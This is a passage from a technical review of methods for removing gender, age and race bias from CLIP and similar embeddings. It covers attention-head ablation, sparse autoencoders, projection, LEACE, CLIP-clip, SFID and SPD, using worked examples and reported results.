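The width $\sigma_i$ depends on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. Averaging the two directions and dividing by the number of points gives $p_{ij}$. For the points $y_i$ on the page, t-SNE computes similar values,

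$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

and it moves the points to make $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$ as small as it can.

Wang, Ma and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the 300 most biased images before and after debiasing. The groups overlap more afterwards, which they take as evidence that the method reduced gender and age bias. But t-SNE plots do not reliably show how far apart groups are. Adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged, because the extra term cancels in the fraction above. For example, suppose squared distances are 1 within groups and 4 between them, so that members of different groups are twice as far apart as members of the same group. Adding 100 to each gives 101 and 104, so members of different groups are now only 1.5% further apart, but the plot is identical.

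Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that even a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with almost no separation between clusters. The opposite error, in which the plot hides real separation, matters more for debiasing. When they added a single point at the overall mean of two clearly separated high-dimensional groups, the clusters disappeared from the plot. Men and women can therefore overlap in a plot even when the embeddings separate them well. The plots are still useful for spotting groups worth inspecting, such as a cluster of film stills with the same background.

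### Lost prejudice or lost expression

Wang, Ma and colleagues built their method for a program that recognises emotions in conversations from the words and the video. They tested it on IEMOCAP, a set of recorded dialogues, and on MELD, which consists of scenes from the television series *Friends*. The figures are F1 scores in percent:

| What they debiased | IEMOCAP | MELD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.29 | 56.35 |
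| Images, for gender and age | 57.61 | 55.09 |
| Words, for five attributes | 57.56 | 55.64 |
| Both | 56.23 | 54.25 |

Debiasing the images lowered F1 by 0.68 points on IEMOCAP and 1.26 on MELD. If F1 behaved like accuracy, this would mean about 11 more errors in IEMOCAP's 1,623 test utterances and 33 more in MELD's 2,610. Training the same model twice with different random starting values can produce differences of that size, so confirming the smaller drop would require repeated runs.

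Wang, Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to prejudice in human emotions, arguing that removing bias also removes something the emotion labels depend on. This could be true if, for instance, annotators see anger more readily in men's faces. But the edit may instead have removed information about the facial expression itself. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) points out that gender and emotion share physical cues in the face, particularly those linked to maturity and dominance. A direction that separates men from women may well include information about the brow and jaw, which also help to show anger.

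The text experiments suggest that the edits also did some general damage. Debiasing the word vectors for race removed almost no bias that clustering could detect, as accuracy on the top 500 words only fell from 75.3% to 75.1%. F1 still fell by 0.48 points on IEMOCAP and 0.52 on MELD, and the removal of bias cannot explain that loss when so little was removed.

Amnesic probing, already used on language models, is a better experiment. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two checks. One removes the same number of random directions and compares the losses. The other gives the removed property back to the model as an explicit label. For emotion recognition, that would mean telling the classifier each speaker's gender and age group after debiasing. If F1 recovers, the classifier had been using gender and age; otherwise, the edit removed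 something else, such as expression.

The comparison with random directions needs several draws. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found so much variation between random directions that a single draw could make a relevant feature look irrelevant. The random directions should also account for about as much of the variation in the embeddings as the removed ones. A first principal component accounts for far more than a typical random direction, so deleting it does more damage whatever it represents.

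### Attention heads in CLIP

Many CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, and their structure makes it possible to look for bias inside the network. In each layer, several attention heads gather information from different patches of the image and add it to a running total. The embedding is that total, so apart from rescaling it is a plain sum:

$$v=z+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}c_{l,h}+\sum_{l}m_l$$

Here $z$ is the starting value, $c_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the contribution of the rest of layer $l$. CLIP can compare each contribution with a text, just as it compares a whole image with a text.

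Yasser and colleagues used this to search the 384 heads of a CLIP ViT-L/14 for gender and age. For each head and each of the 42 FACET occupations, they averaged the head's contribution over the occupation's images and compared the average with texts for the occupation ("Physician") and for demographic groups ("Woman"). They kept heads whose average was clearly closer to one group and also somewhat related to the occupation. To test whether a head mattered, they replaced its contribution with its average over all images, so the head could no longer distinguish between people.

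This identified four gender heads, all in the last three layers. As a control, Yasser and colleagues repeated the test ten times with four random heads from the same layers.

| | Before | Four gender heads averaged | Four random heads averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér's V for gender, overall | 0.381 | 0.362 | 0.381 |
| Accuracy, all occupations | 64.30% | 64.72% | 64.16% |
| Female doctors labelled doctor | 13.4% | 29.6% | – |
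| Female doctors labelled nurse | 78.2% | 55.3% | – |
| Male doctors labelled doctor | 37.2% | 38.3% | – |
| Female craftspeople recognised | 31.6% | 41.1% | – |
| Male craftspeople recognised | 41.5% | 38.6% | – |

The overall drop in V is only 5%, but it is about ten times the standard deviation of the random results. The improvement for doctors is much larger. CLIP recognised 53 of the 179 female doctors instead of 24, while the results for men hardly changed. Averaging just one head in the final layer, L23H4, raised the share of female doctors recognised to 26.3% and accounted for 87% of the fall in V for doctors.

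The control shows that these four heads are unusual, but it is weaker evidence that the method used to find them works. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds and kept the one that lowered V most without reducing accuracy. They measured both on the same images they used for the final result. L23H4 is one of only 16 heads in its layer, so a search through random sets would soon have found it too. A separate analysis, which describes each head by the texts that best explain its variation, provides better support. For L23H4, these texts included "A photo of a woman".

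Averaging the heads did not make CLIP neutral. Accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points, because being a woman had counted as evidence for "nurse" and most of the nurses in FACET are women. The gap among craftspeople reversed, so CLIP now recognises women slightly more often than men. Of the 19 occupations with significant gender differences, 11 became more accurate and 7 became less accurate. Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend the procedure for diagnosing bias rather than removing it.

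They found three heads for age, but averaging them had no comparable effect. V for age fell from 0.224 to 0.222, while averaging random heads gave 0.226. CLIP still recognised 44.8% of the older guards, and V for guards rose slightly. L23H4 was one of the three heads, so the same head seems to carry information about both attributes.

Yasser and colleagues suggest that age is spread more widely through the encoder. The search method could also be at fault, since it relied on texts such as "Elder" and "Youth", and text directions sort faces by age less accurately than directions fitted to photographs. Only seven occupations showed significant age differences to begin with, so there was also less to find.

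In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) used images of people whose gender goes against the stereotype for their occupation. They looked for heads that influenced CLIP's decision more when it got the occupation wrong than when it got it right. They then averaged those heads and strengthened occupation-related content in others. The images were artificial portraits of men and women in 177 occupations. Unlike Yasser and colleagues, they used different occupations for finding the heads (25) and for testing (152).

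The average accuracy gap between men and women fell from 16.3 to 9.4 points in CLIP ViT-B/16, from 12.9 to 9.8 in ViT-L/14 and from 15.2 to 10.1 in ViT-H/14. These figures combine averaging the heads with strengthening the occupation content, and Yeo and colleagues found that averaging was the less effective of the two. When they only averaged heads and searched FairFace for words such as "evil", MaxSkew (multiplied by 100) fell from 31.3 to 16.8 in ViT-B/16, but only from 30.1 to 26.2 in ViT-L/14 and from 13.3 to 12.0 in ViT-H/14.

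They also tried to separate heads that represent an attribute from heads that link it to a class. This worked for birds and backgrounds, where one head represented the background and another linked it to the type of bird. For gender, the two sets of heads were the same. Disabling the heads that link "woman" to "nurse" therefore also weakens the representation of women, which is needed to search for "a woman on a bicycle". *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined every layer of models that generate text about images and also found that a good diagnosis does not lead directly to a good intervention.

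### Sparse autoencoders

An attention head mixes many kinds of information, and averaging it removes all of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to split an embedding into smaller parts that each have one meaning. It is a small network that expands the embedding into a much longer list of numbers, called features or neurons, and then rebuilds the embedding from them:

$$\phi(v)=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\top(v-b_1)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^\top\phi(v)+b_2$$

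The function $\sigma$ sets most features to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

$$\|v-\hat v\|^2+\lambda\|\phi(v)\|_1$$

The network can use only a few features for each image, so it works best when each feature represents something that appears in many images, such as a beard or a pair of glasses.

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's representations of FairFace photographs, with eight times as many features as each representation has numbers. Training needs no labels, but finding the "social neurons" does. A feature is a candidate for women if it is active in at least 90% of the photographs of women and fewer than 90% of those of men. The method then chooses the candidate with the highest average activation. The rule is less strict than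 it seems, since a feature active for 91% of women and 89% of men would pass.

To debias an image, they set the chosen features to zero, rebuild the vector and mix it with the original:

$$v'=\alpha\hat v+(1-\alpha)v$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and CLIP ViT-B/16, MaxSkew for gender (again multiplied by 100) fell from 21.9 to 14.2 for searches with adjectives and from 33.5 to 21.5 for occupations. It stayed at about 20 for activities. With a larger encoder, ViT-L/14 at a higher resolution, it fell for all three types of search, for example from 31.5 to 20.4 for occupations.

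However, switching off random features works almost as well for gender:

| Skew by | $\alpha$ | Random features off | Matching features off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.6 | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| Gender | 1.0 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| Age | 0.6 | 95.8 | 83.2 |
| Age | 1.0 | 90.1 | 72.7 |
| Race | 0.6 | 61.0 | 55.8 |
| Race | 1.0 | 57.6 | 43.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement for gender must therefore come from passing the image through the autoencoder, whichever features are off, probably because the reconstruction is imperfect. On Imagenette, a test with ten easy classes, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 97.5% at $\alpha=0.6$ and to 59.1% at $\alpha=1$. A damaged embedding ranks faces more randomly, and a random ranking of FairFace would have a gender skew of only about 2. For age and race, switching off the relevant features lowers the skew well below the level reached by switching off random features.

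This is the reverse of the result for attention heads, where gender was easy to locate and age was not. An and colleagues chose their age features with labelled faces instead of texts, which may explain their success with age. For gender, they switched off one feature for men and one for women, but the remaining features evidently still contain much information about gender. A probe predicted gender correctly for 95.9% of faces before the edit and 95.2% afterwards, and its accuracy was still 92.7% with $\alpha=1$.

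The age and gender features also overlap. Switching off the age features reduced gender skew from 10.6 to 9.2, more than switching off the gender features did, and 10 of the 25 age features leaned towards one gender. Features depend on the training photographs too. When An and colleagues trained on CelebA instead of FairFace, the images that most strongly activated a "female" feature also shared a hairstyle. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that features for beards, blond hair and glasses were all tied to a classifier's gender predictions on CelebA. A search may still need information about glasses, even if they predict gender well.

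The images that activate a feature can share several properties, and looking at them cannot show which one the feature represents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) proposes a stricter test that uses synthetic pairs of pictures differing in exactly one attribute. Features that match the attribute should respond to the difference, and others should not. The pairs show birds and everyday objects. A similar test for gender would require editing a face from male to female without changing hair, make-up or age, which is hard to do and perhaps hard to define.

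Setting features to zero may also be a poor way to use them. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on about 37 million images and tested it on hair colour in CelebA. Zeroing the gender features lowered MaxSkew from 0.294 to 0.263, but it also lowered the score for the worst-served group from 0.755 to 0.528, where 0.5 is guessing. They got better results by combining the encoder weights of the same features into a single bias direction and removing that from the original embedding, which lowered MaxSkew to 0.235 with a worst-group score of 0.629. A milder version lowered MaxSkew to 0.261 and kept the worst-group score at 0.752.

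## Removing directions or coordinates from finished embeddings

Post-hoc debiasing edits the embeddings an encoder has already produced, without changing the encoder. It takes little computation and works even on encoders that only their developer can retrain. Some methods remove directions, which may combine several coordinates of the embedding, while others delete or overwrite individual coordinates.

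### Projection

Any embedding $v$ is the sum of a part along the bias direction $b$ and a part perpendicular to it. Since $b$ has length 1, the first part is $(b\cdot v)\,b$. Projection subtracts it:

$$v'=v-(b\cdot v)\,b$$

Taking the dot product with $b$ gives $b\cdot v'=b\cdot v-b\cdot v=0$, so every edited embedding has a gender score of zero. This is also the smallest edit that achieves a zero score, because the embeddings with that score form a flat surface and the shortest path to a flat surface is perpendicular to it. Thong and Snoek apply the formula to the features of a trained image classifier, just before the layers that choose a class. To remove several perpendicular directions at once, we put them in the rows of a matrix $U$ and compute $v'=v-U^\top Uv$.

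The eight photographs of doctors and nurses show how much the result depends on the choice of $b$. Their embeddings have two coordinates, gender and occupation, so removing one direction leaves a line on which a single number gives each photograph's position.

| Person | Photographs | After removing (0.89, 0.45) | After removing (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | 3 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Male nurse | 1 | −1.34 | −1 |
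| Female doctor | 1 | 1.34 | 1 |
| Female nurse | 3 | −0.45 | −1 |
| Average man | | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average woman | | 0 | −0.5 |

Removing the difference of means, (0.89, 0.45), gives men and women the same average. But that direction includes some occupation, so removing it also removes some of the occupation information from the male doctors' embeddings. They end up at 0.45, while the female doctor is at 1.34. A search for "doctor" that ranked images by dot product would now put her first.

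Removing the true gender direction, (1, 0), makes the embeddings of male and female doctors identical. The average embeddings of men and women still differ, because three of the four men are doctors and only one of the four women is.

The first edit serves the overall aim, and the second serves the within-label aim. No edit can meet both aims here without erasing the difference between the occupations, because men and women hold these occupations in different proportions.

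In both columns, guessing "man" for every number above zero is right for six of the eight people. A nonlinear probe can get all eight right in the first column, because all four kinds of people have different positions there and the probe can learn that 0.45 means a man and 1.34 a woman. In the second column, no probe can get more than six right.

Cosine similarity rescales every embedding to length 1, which can make the averages differ again. In the first column, it would move all the doctors to 1 and all the nurses to −1. Removing one direction out of 512 changes the lengths much less, but anyone who needs equal averages should check them after rescaling.

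### Repeated projection

After one projection, a new classifier can often still predict the attribute from what is left. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore use iterative nullspace projection, which alternates between training a linear classifier and removing its direction. They stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the largest group. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so a single projection matrix can replace the sequence. A classifier for nine age bins has nine sets of weights, so one round can remove several directions.

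The stopping rule can destroy information other than gender. In the example, a support vector machine finds the direction (1, 0) in the first round. Removing it leaves only occupation, which still predicts gender for six of the eight people, so the second round removes occupation too and every photograph ends up at (0, 0).

Ravfogel and colleagues noticed a related problem. Gender can be unpredictable across a whole dataset but still predictable among the nurses. To address this, they train each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation. In the example, this version would stop after the first round, because the four doctors are then identical to one another, and so are the four nurses.

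They tested the basic method on word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier initially separated the two genders perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The single projection that Haghighatkhah and colleagues recommend hid gender from linear classifiers about as well, and it changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

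*Shielded Representations* (2023) points out another drawback, which is that every projection shortens the embeddings, so enough rounds would reduce them to zero. It replaces the linear classifier with a neural network $f$, whose output is positive for one group and negative for the other, and moves each embedding towards the boundary where the network is undecided:

$$v'=v-\frac{f(v)}{\|\nabla f(v)\|^2}\,\nabla f(v)$$

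The gradient $\nabla f(v)$ is the direction in which the output rises fastest. If $f$ is linear, the method is ordinary projection. If $f$ is nonlinear, the direction differs between images, so the method does not remove the same dimension from all of them.

### Equal means and what they guarantee

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows that a linear classifier can learn nothing about an attribute from embeddings if and only if all groups have the same mean embedding, or equivalently, every coordinate has zero covariance with the attribute.

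The proof that equal means are enough is short. A linear predictor outputs $w\cdot v+c$, and training minimises the average of some loss $L$. If the loss is convex, meaning that its curve never bends downwards, replacing every embedding by the mean of its group, $\mu_z$, cannot raise the average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w\cdot v+c,\;z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(w\cdot\mu_z+c,\;z)\big]$$

If the means are equal, the prediction on the right is the same for everyone, so no linear predictor has a lower loss than the best constant guess. The result applies to logistic regression, least squares and support vector machines, since all three minimise convex losses.

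It does not cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss. The first column of the table has equal means, yet a threshold at zero classifies six people correctly. Logistic regression would not find that threshold, because the three male doctors lie on the correct side by 0.45 each and the male nurse lies on the wrong side by 1.34, three times as far. These cancel out, so training leaves the weight at zero. Accuracy counts only how many people are on the correct side.

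Many edits produce equal means, including the removal of the difference of means by ordinary projection. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that does so with the smallest average squared change. It first whitens the embeddings, then removes the directions that covary with the attribute, and finally reverses the whitening. For two groups with a difference of means $\delta$, an overall mean $\mu$ and an overall covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the three steps reduce to

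$$v'=v-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

In the example, $\delta$ is (2, 1), and the fraction is 1/2 for every man and −1/2 for every woman. LEACE therefore subtracts (1, 0.5) from each man and adds it to each woman. The average squared change is 1.25, compared with 1.40 for ordinary projection. The male doctors land at (0, 0.5) and the female doctor at (0, 1.5), so LEACE has the same side effect as ordinary projection, even though it changes the embeddings less.

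For $k$ groups, LEACE removes at most $k-1$ dimensions. In an experiment on a language model with 18 parts of speech, it removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 and still left the parts of speech partly predictable. LEACE can also use exact ages instead of age bins, but the guarantee then applies only to least-squares regression.

Refitting a classifier to edited embeddings can bring back some of the bias that the editing removed. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from a language model's embeddings of short biographies, then predicted each person's profession. The typical difference between men and women in the share of people classified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier to the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the difference to 0.158.

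In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to embeddings of CelebA face photographs from CLIP and three other encoders. They tested 85 pairs of labels, each with one label to predict and one to hide, such as smiling and high cheekbones. They measured how often a probe ranked a random person with the hidden attribute above a random person without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On the photographs used to fit LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5, as the mathematics requires. On photographs of other people, it scored between 0.54 and 0.55 because the estimated means are slightly wrong. A small neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

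The score of exactly 0.5 is not evidence that the edit worked, because any embeddings would get the same score. A useful test needs images of new people and a nonlinear probe.

Making the means equal reduces task performance most when the attribute and the task are strongly associated. He and colleagues also tested chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the hidden attribute was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The tube was present in 39% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1% of the others. After LEACE, the score of a linear detector for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones, the same effect that put the male doctors below the female doctor. The score of a small neural network fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897.

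Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the means separately within each task label. After this edit, the linear detector scored 0.865. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was about as easy to detect as after LEACE (0.767 with TC-LEACE, 0.771 with LEACE). In the example with eight photographs, TC-LEACE puts male and female doctors at the same point, as removing (1, 0) does. TC-LEACE needs task labels to fit the edit but not to apply it. On CelebA, it clearly helped only for strongly associated pairs.

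### Dropping or overwriting coordinates

CLIP-clip, from Wang, Liu and Wang, deletes whole coordinates. For each coordinate $V_i$ it estimates the mutual information with the gender label $g$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(V_i;g)=\sum_{v,\,g}p(v,g)\,\log\frac{p(v,g)}{p(v)\,p(g)}$$

For continuous values, an integral replaces the sum over $v$. The method ranks the coordinates, drops the top 100 from both the image and the text embeddings, and computes cosine similarity on the rest.

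Wang, Liu and Wang measured the results with Bias@10 and with Recall@K, the percentage of captions whose own photograph appears among the top $K$ results:

| Test images | Bias@10, before and after | Recall@1, before and after | Recall@10, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 1,000 images | 0.265 → 0.206 | 48.2 → 46.1 | 88.0 → 86.0 |
| COCO, 5,000 images | 0.213 → 0.161 | 28.7 → 27.3 | 64.7 → 62.0 |
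| Flickr30K | 0.359 → 0.295 | 67.2 → 63.9 | 93.6 → 91.3 |

Bias fell by 18% to 24%, and recall fell by one to three points. General damage to the embeddings probably does not explain the improvement on COCO. Smith and colleagues found that a random ranking of COCO's validation images has a Bias@10 of 0.40. If the test images have a similar excess of men, a more random ranking would have raised Bias@10. Dropping 400 coordinates instead of 100 severely damaged the embeddings, cutting Recall@1 on the smaller COCO set from 46.1 to 11.3.

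They also tested Google Images results for 100 occupations, comparing how similar each occupation's name was to its photographs of men and to its photographs of women. The average difference fell by 42%, from 0.0111 to 0.0064, but the difference increased for doctors and police officers.

CLIP-clip's weakness is that nothing in CLIP's training ties gender to particular coordinates. The training loss depends only on cosine similarities, which stay the same if we rotate all the image and text embeddings together. But the rotation changes the individual coordinates, and therefore what CLIP-clip deletes.

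In the eight photographs, the gender coordinate has 1 bit of mutual information with gender and the occupation coordinate has 0.19, so dropping the higher one works perfectly. Now rotate the embeddings by 45 degrees:

| Person | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | 1.41 | 0 |
| Male nurse | 0 | 1.41 |
| Female doctor | 0 | −1.41 |
| Female nurse | −1.41 | 0 |

The first coordinate has 0.75 bits and the second has 0.25. Dropping the first makes the male doctors identical to the female nurses, which destroys most of the information about occupation. Projection gives the same result before and after the rotation, as long as $b$ rotates too.

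*A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (Jung, Jang and Wang, 2024) introduces selective feature imputation for debiasing (SFID), which overwrites coordinates instead of dropping them. SFID trains a random forest to predict gender from embeddings of FairFace photographs and selects the coordinates most important to the forest's predictions. Unlike CLIP-clip's score, this selection can reflect combinations of coordinates. SFID then finds validation photographs for which the forest's predictions have low confidence, averages their values in each selected coordinate, and uses those averages to overwrite the same coordinates in every new embedding.

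Overwriting keeps the embedding at its original length, which matters when another network, such as a caption generator, expects a fixed number of inputs. Jung and colleagues also argue that values from photographs for which the forest's predictions are uncertain change the embedding's meaning less than zeros or random noise. But these photographs may not be neutral in other respects. If most of them show babies or blurred faces, every embedding receives values typical of such images.

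The values SFID substitutes have little effect on image search. They are the same for every photograph, so for a given query they add the same amount to every dot product and do not change the ranking. Apart from the rescaling in cosine similarity, SFID ranks images using only the coordinates it did not overwrite, much as CLIP-clip does. The substituted values can affect classification because they add a different amount to each class's score.

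### Coordinates against subspaces

Zhao and colleagues tested SFID's assumptions and proposed subspace projection debiasing (SPD) as a replacement. SPD finds the bias subspace $U$ by iterative nullspace projection and removes it. It then adds back the part of an average embedding $\bar v_{\text{low}}$ that lies in this subspace, with the average taken over photographs on which a random forest is unsure:

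$$v''=v-U^\top Uv+U^\top U\,\bar v_{\text{low}}$$

The added term is the same for every image, so it doesn't restore any differences between people. It has little effect on the results. With CLIP ViT-B/32, it raised accuracy on FACET's occupations from 51.0% to 51.3% and left the gender gap about the same.

They trained linear probes on FairFace embeddings from the same encoder before and after each edit. SFID overwrote 100 of the 512 coordinates. Each column below shows the accuracy for an attribute after an edit aimed at that attribute:

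| Edit | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| SFID, 100 coordinates | 94.0% | 70.9% | 59.6% |
| SPD, 1 direction | 92.9% | 71.5% | 60.2% |
| SPD, 5 directions | 67.7% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| SPD, 10 directions | 59.3% | 19.1% | 29.6% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 14.3% | 11.1% |

SFID barely changed the probes' accuracy, as one would expect if gender is spread over the whole embedding. If every coordinate contributed equally to the difference between men and women, overwriting 100 of the 512 would shorten the difference by only about 10%, because $\sqrt{412/512}$ is 0.90. Choosing the most informative coordinates shortens it more, but evidently not enough to stop a newly trained probe from predicting gender.

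Zhao and colleagues also object that SFID's coordinates for different attributes overlap. Of the 100 selected for gender, 37 were also selected for race and 31 for age. Two random selections of 100 would share about 20, so these overlaps are moderately above chance, while race and age share 20, no more than expected by chance. Overwriting the gender coordinates barely affected the accuracy of the other probes, which fell from 71.4% to 71.3% for race and from 60.2% to 59.9% for age.

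SPD can do more damage to other attributes. Removing ten gender directions hardly changed the accuracy of the race and age probes, but removing ten age directions cut gender accuracy to 55.5% and race accuracy to 30.8%. The age edit hid gender better than the gender edit did, which left gender accuracy at 59.3%. With five age directions removed, gender accuracy was still 94.0%, so most of the loss came from the last five directions. Gerych and colleagues warn that projection can also strengthen biases nobody was trying to remove.

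For the practical tests, Zhao and colleagues removed five directions. They classified occupations in FACET and searched 1,000 Flickr30K images with gender-neutral captions. Their "demographic-parity gap" is a gap in recall, as Jung and colleagues, whose setup they follow, also describe it. These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/32, with standard deviations:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Recall gap (points) | Recall@1 (%) | Skew, top 100 |
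|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 ± 0.6 | 11.60 ± 0.93 | 58.9 ± 0.5 | 0.172 ± 0.099 |
| CLIP-clip, 60 coordinates | 51.6 ± 0.5 | 10.80 ± 0.80 | 57.7 ± 0.7 | 0.092 ± 0.093 |
| SFID, 100 coordinates | 52.1 ± 0.5 | 10.15 ± 0.85 | 58.5 ± 0.7 | 0.074 ± 0.062 |
| SPD, 5 directions | 51.3 ± 0.5 | 9.94 ± 0.76 | 59.7 ± 0.5 | 0.070 ± 0.057 |

SPD has the smallest gap and skew, but its lead over SFID is well within the noise. It leads by 0.21 points on the gap, where the standard deviations are about 0.8, and by 0.004 on the skew, where they are about 0.06.

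The evidence of improvement over the unedited encoder is stronger for search than for the recall gap. In search, skew fell by 0.10 on average over ten runs, nearly three times the standard error if the runs are independent. The recall gap fell by 1.66 points, and the standard error of that fall would be about 1.2 if the gaps with and without the edit were estimated independently. Both estimates use the same FACET images, so resampling the images and recomputing both gaps each time would give a more precise standard error.

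The results are similar for the other two encoders. With CLIP ResNet-50, the recall gap fell from 11.08 to 9.63 with SFID and 9.55 with SPD, and the skew fell from 0.188 to 0.141 and 0.118. With XVLM, the gap fell from 11.72 to 9.91 and 9.85, and the skew from 0.236 to 0.203 and 0.186. SPD scores better than SFID on fairness in every comparison, which is some evidence of a small advantage, although the tests share images and are not independent. SPD lowered XVLM's Recall@1 by 1.6 points.

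### Why erasing more information gained so little

Five projections took the gender probe from 94.7% to 67.7%, while SFID took it only to 94.0%, and yet the results are nearly the same. The likeliest reason is that a probe and a search use gender differently. A search ranks images by their similarity to a fixed query $w$, so the average advantage of men over women, ignoring the rescaling, is

$$w\cdot(\mu_{\text{men}}-\mu_{\text{women}})$$

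This depends on how far apart the means are. A probe learns its own weights, so it can use a tiny difference if the coordinate otherwise varies little.

Suppose gender shifts one coordinate by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, and another by 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the variation is normal and independent, a probe with both coordinates is right about 97% of the time. A query that weights the coordinates equally favours men by 1.1. The two edits below have opposite effects:

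| Edit | Probe accuracy | Men's advantage in the search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 1.1 |
| Remove the large, noisy difference | 95% | 0.1 |
| Remove the small, clean difference | 84% | 1.0 |

The first edit resembles SFID, which barely affected the probe but more than halved the skew. The second resembles a round of iterative nullspace projection, because a classifier gives most weight to differences with little noise. This may be why removing one direction from CLIP ResNet-50 lowered the skew only from 0.188 to 0.161. One could test this explanation on real embeddings by computing $w\cdot(\mu_{\text{men}}-\mu_{\text{women}})$ for every query before and after each edit. The comparison should also include removing the difference of means, which would make this product zero for every query, at least on the photographs used to estimate the difference.

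The skew for ViT-B/32 also had little room to fall further. If we draw 100 images at random from a collection of 500 men and 500 women, the skew averages about 0.08 by chance. SFID's 0.074 and SPD's 0.070 are already at that level, so the test could not have detected a better method. The real collection may have a different gender balance, which would change the 0.08 somewhat. Chance does not explain the result for XVLM, whose skew stayed at 0.186.

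Chance also adds to the recall gap, because the gap is an average of absolute differences, so random differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. For an occupation with 250 women and 700 men, a classifier with a 50% chance of recognising each person, regardless of gender, would have an expected gap of about 3 points. The gap that remains after SPD is more than three times that, so chance doesn't explain most of it.

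The change of dataset is one possible explanation, since directions estimated from FairFace's faces can miss gender cues in FACET's whole scenes. The 67.7% probe accuracy was also measured on FairFace, and a gender probe trained on the edited FACET embeddings might be much more accurate.

The rest of the gap may come from content that correlates with gender, for example if the female doctors in FACET wear scrubs more often than the male ones. Removing information about scrubs as well would narrow the gap, but the classifier needs that information to recognise nurses and surgeons.

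Going beyond five directions did not help in the one test that varied the number. Zhao and colleagues repeated the Flickr30K search for CLIP ResNet-50:

| Directions removed | Recall@1 (%) | Skew, top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.2 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 57.1 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 57.0 | 0.153 |
| 5 | 57.0 | 0.118 |
| 7 | 55.5 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 55.3 | 0.117 |

The standard deviations of the skew are again close to 0.1, so it is uncertain exactly where the skew drops between three and five directions. The loss of recall between five and ten directions is clearer, at 1.7 points with standard deviations of about 0.6, and the skew did not improve over that range.

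## Side effects on other attributes, and rotation instead of projection

Removing one attribute from an embedding can also change how it relates to other attributes. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, removing ten age directions also hid much of the information about gender and race. An edit can also strengthen a bias it wasn't meant to change. For example, Marzyeh Ghassemi says in MIT News' *Solving the “Whac-a-mole dilemma”* that removing racial bias from a search for clinical staff could amplify its gender bias. Gerych and colleagues, including Ghassemi, derive a formula for this effect and propose rotating embeddings instead of projecting them.

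### How projection changes other biases

Suppose we want to remove gender from the embedding $v$ of a search query such as "a photo of a boss". Let $Pv$ be the part of $v$ inside the gender subspace, so that projection leaves $v-Pv$. To find out what happens to age, let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be unit vectors that represent older and younger people. The query's bias towards older people is the difference between two cosine similarities:

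$$\text{bias}(v)=\cos(v,d_1)-\cos(v,d_2)=\frac{v\cdot(d_1-d_2)}{\|v\|}$$

Putting $v-Pv$ in place of $v$ gives

$$\text{bias}(v-Pv)=\frac{\|v\|}{\|v-Pv\|}\,\text{bias}(v)-\frac{Pv\cdot(d_1-d_2)}{\|v-Pv\|}$$

If the gender subspace is perpendicular to both age vectors, the second term is zero, and projection multiplies the age bias by the query's original length divided by its remaining length. For a query of length 1 with a gender part of length 0.6, the remaining length is $\sqrt{1-0.36}=0.8$, so the factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25 and an age bias of 0.10 becomes 0.125. The bias grows because age makes up a larger share of the query, although the query contains no more information about age than before.

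The factor is close to 1 unless projection removes a lot. Removing a part of length 0.25 multiplies other biases by 1.03, and a 20% increase requires removing a part of length 0.55.

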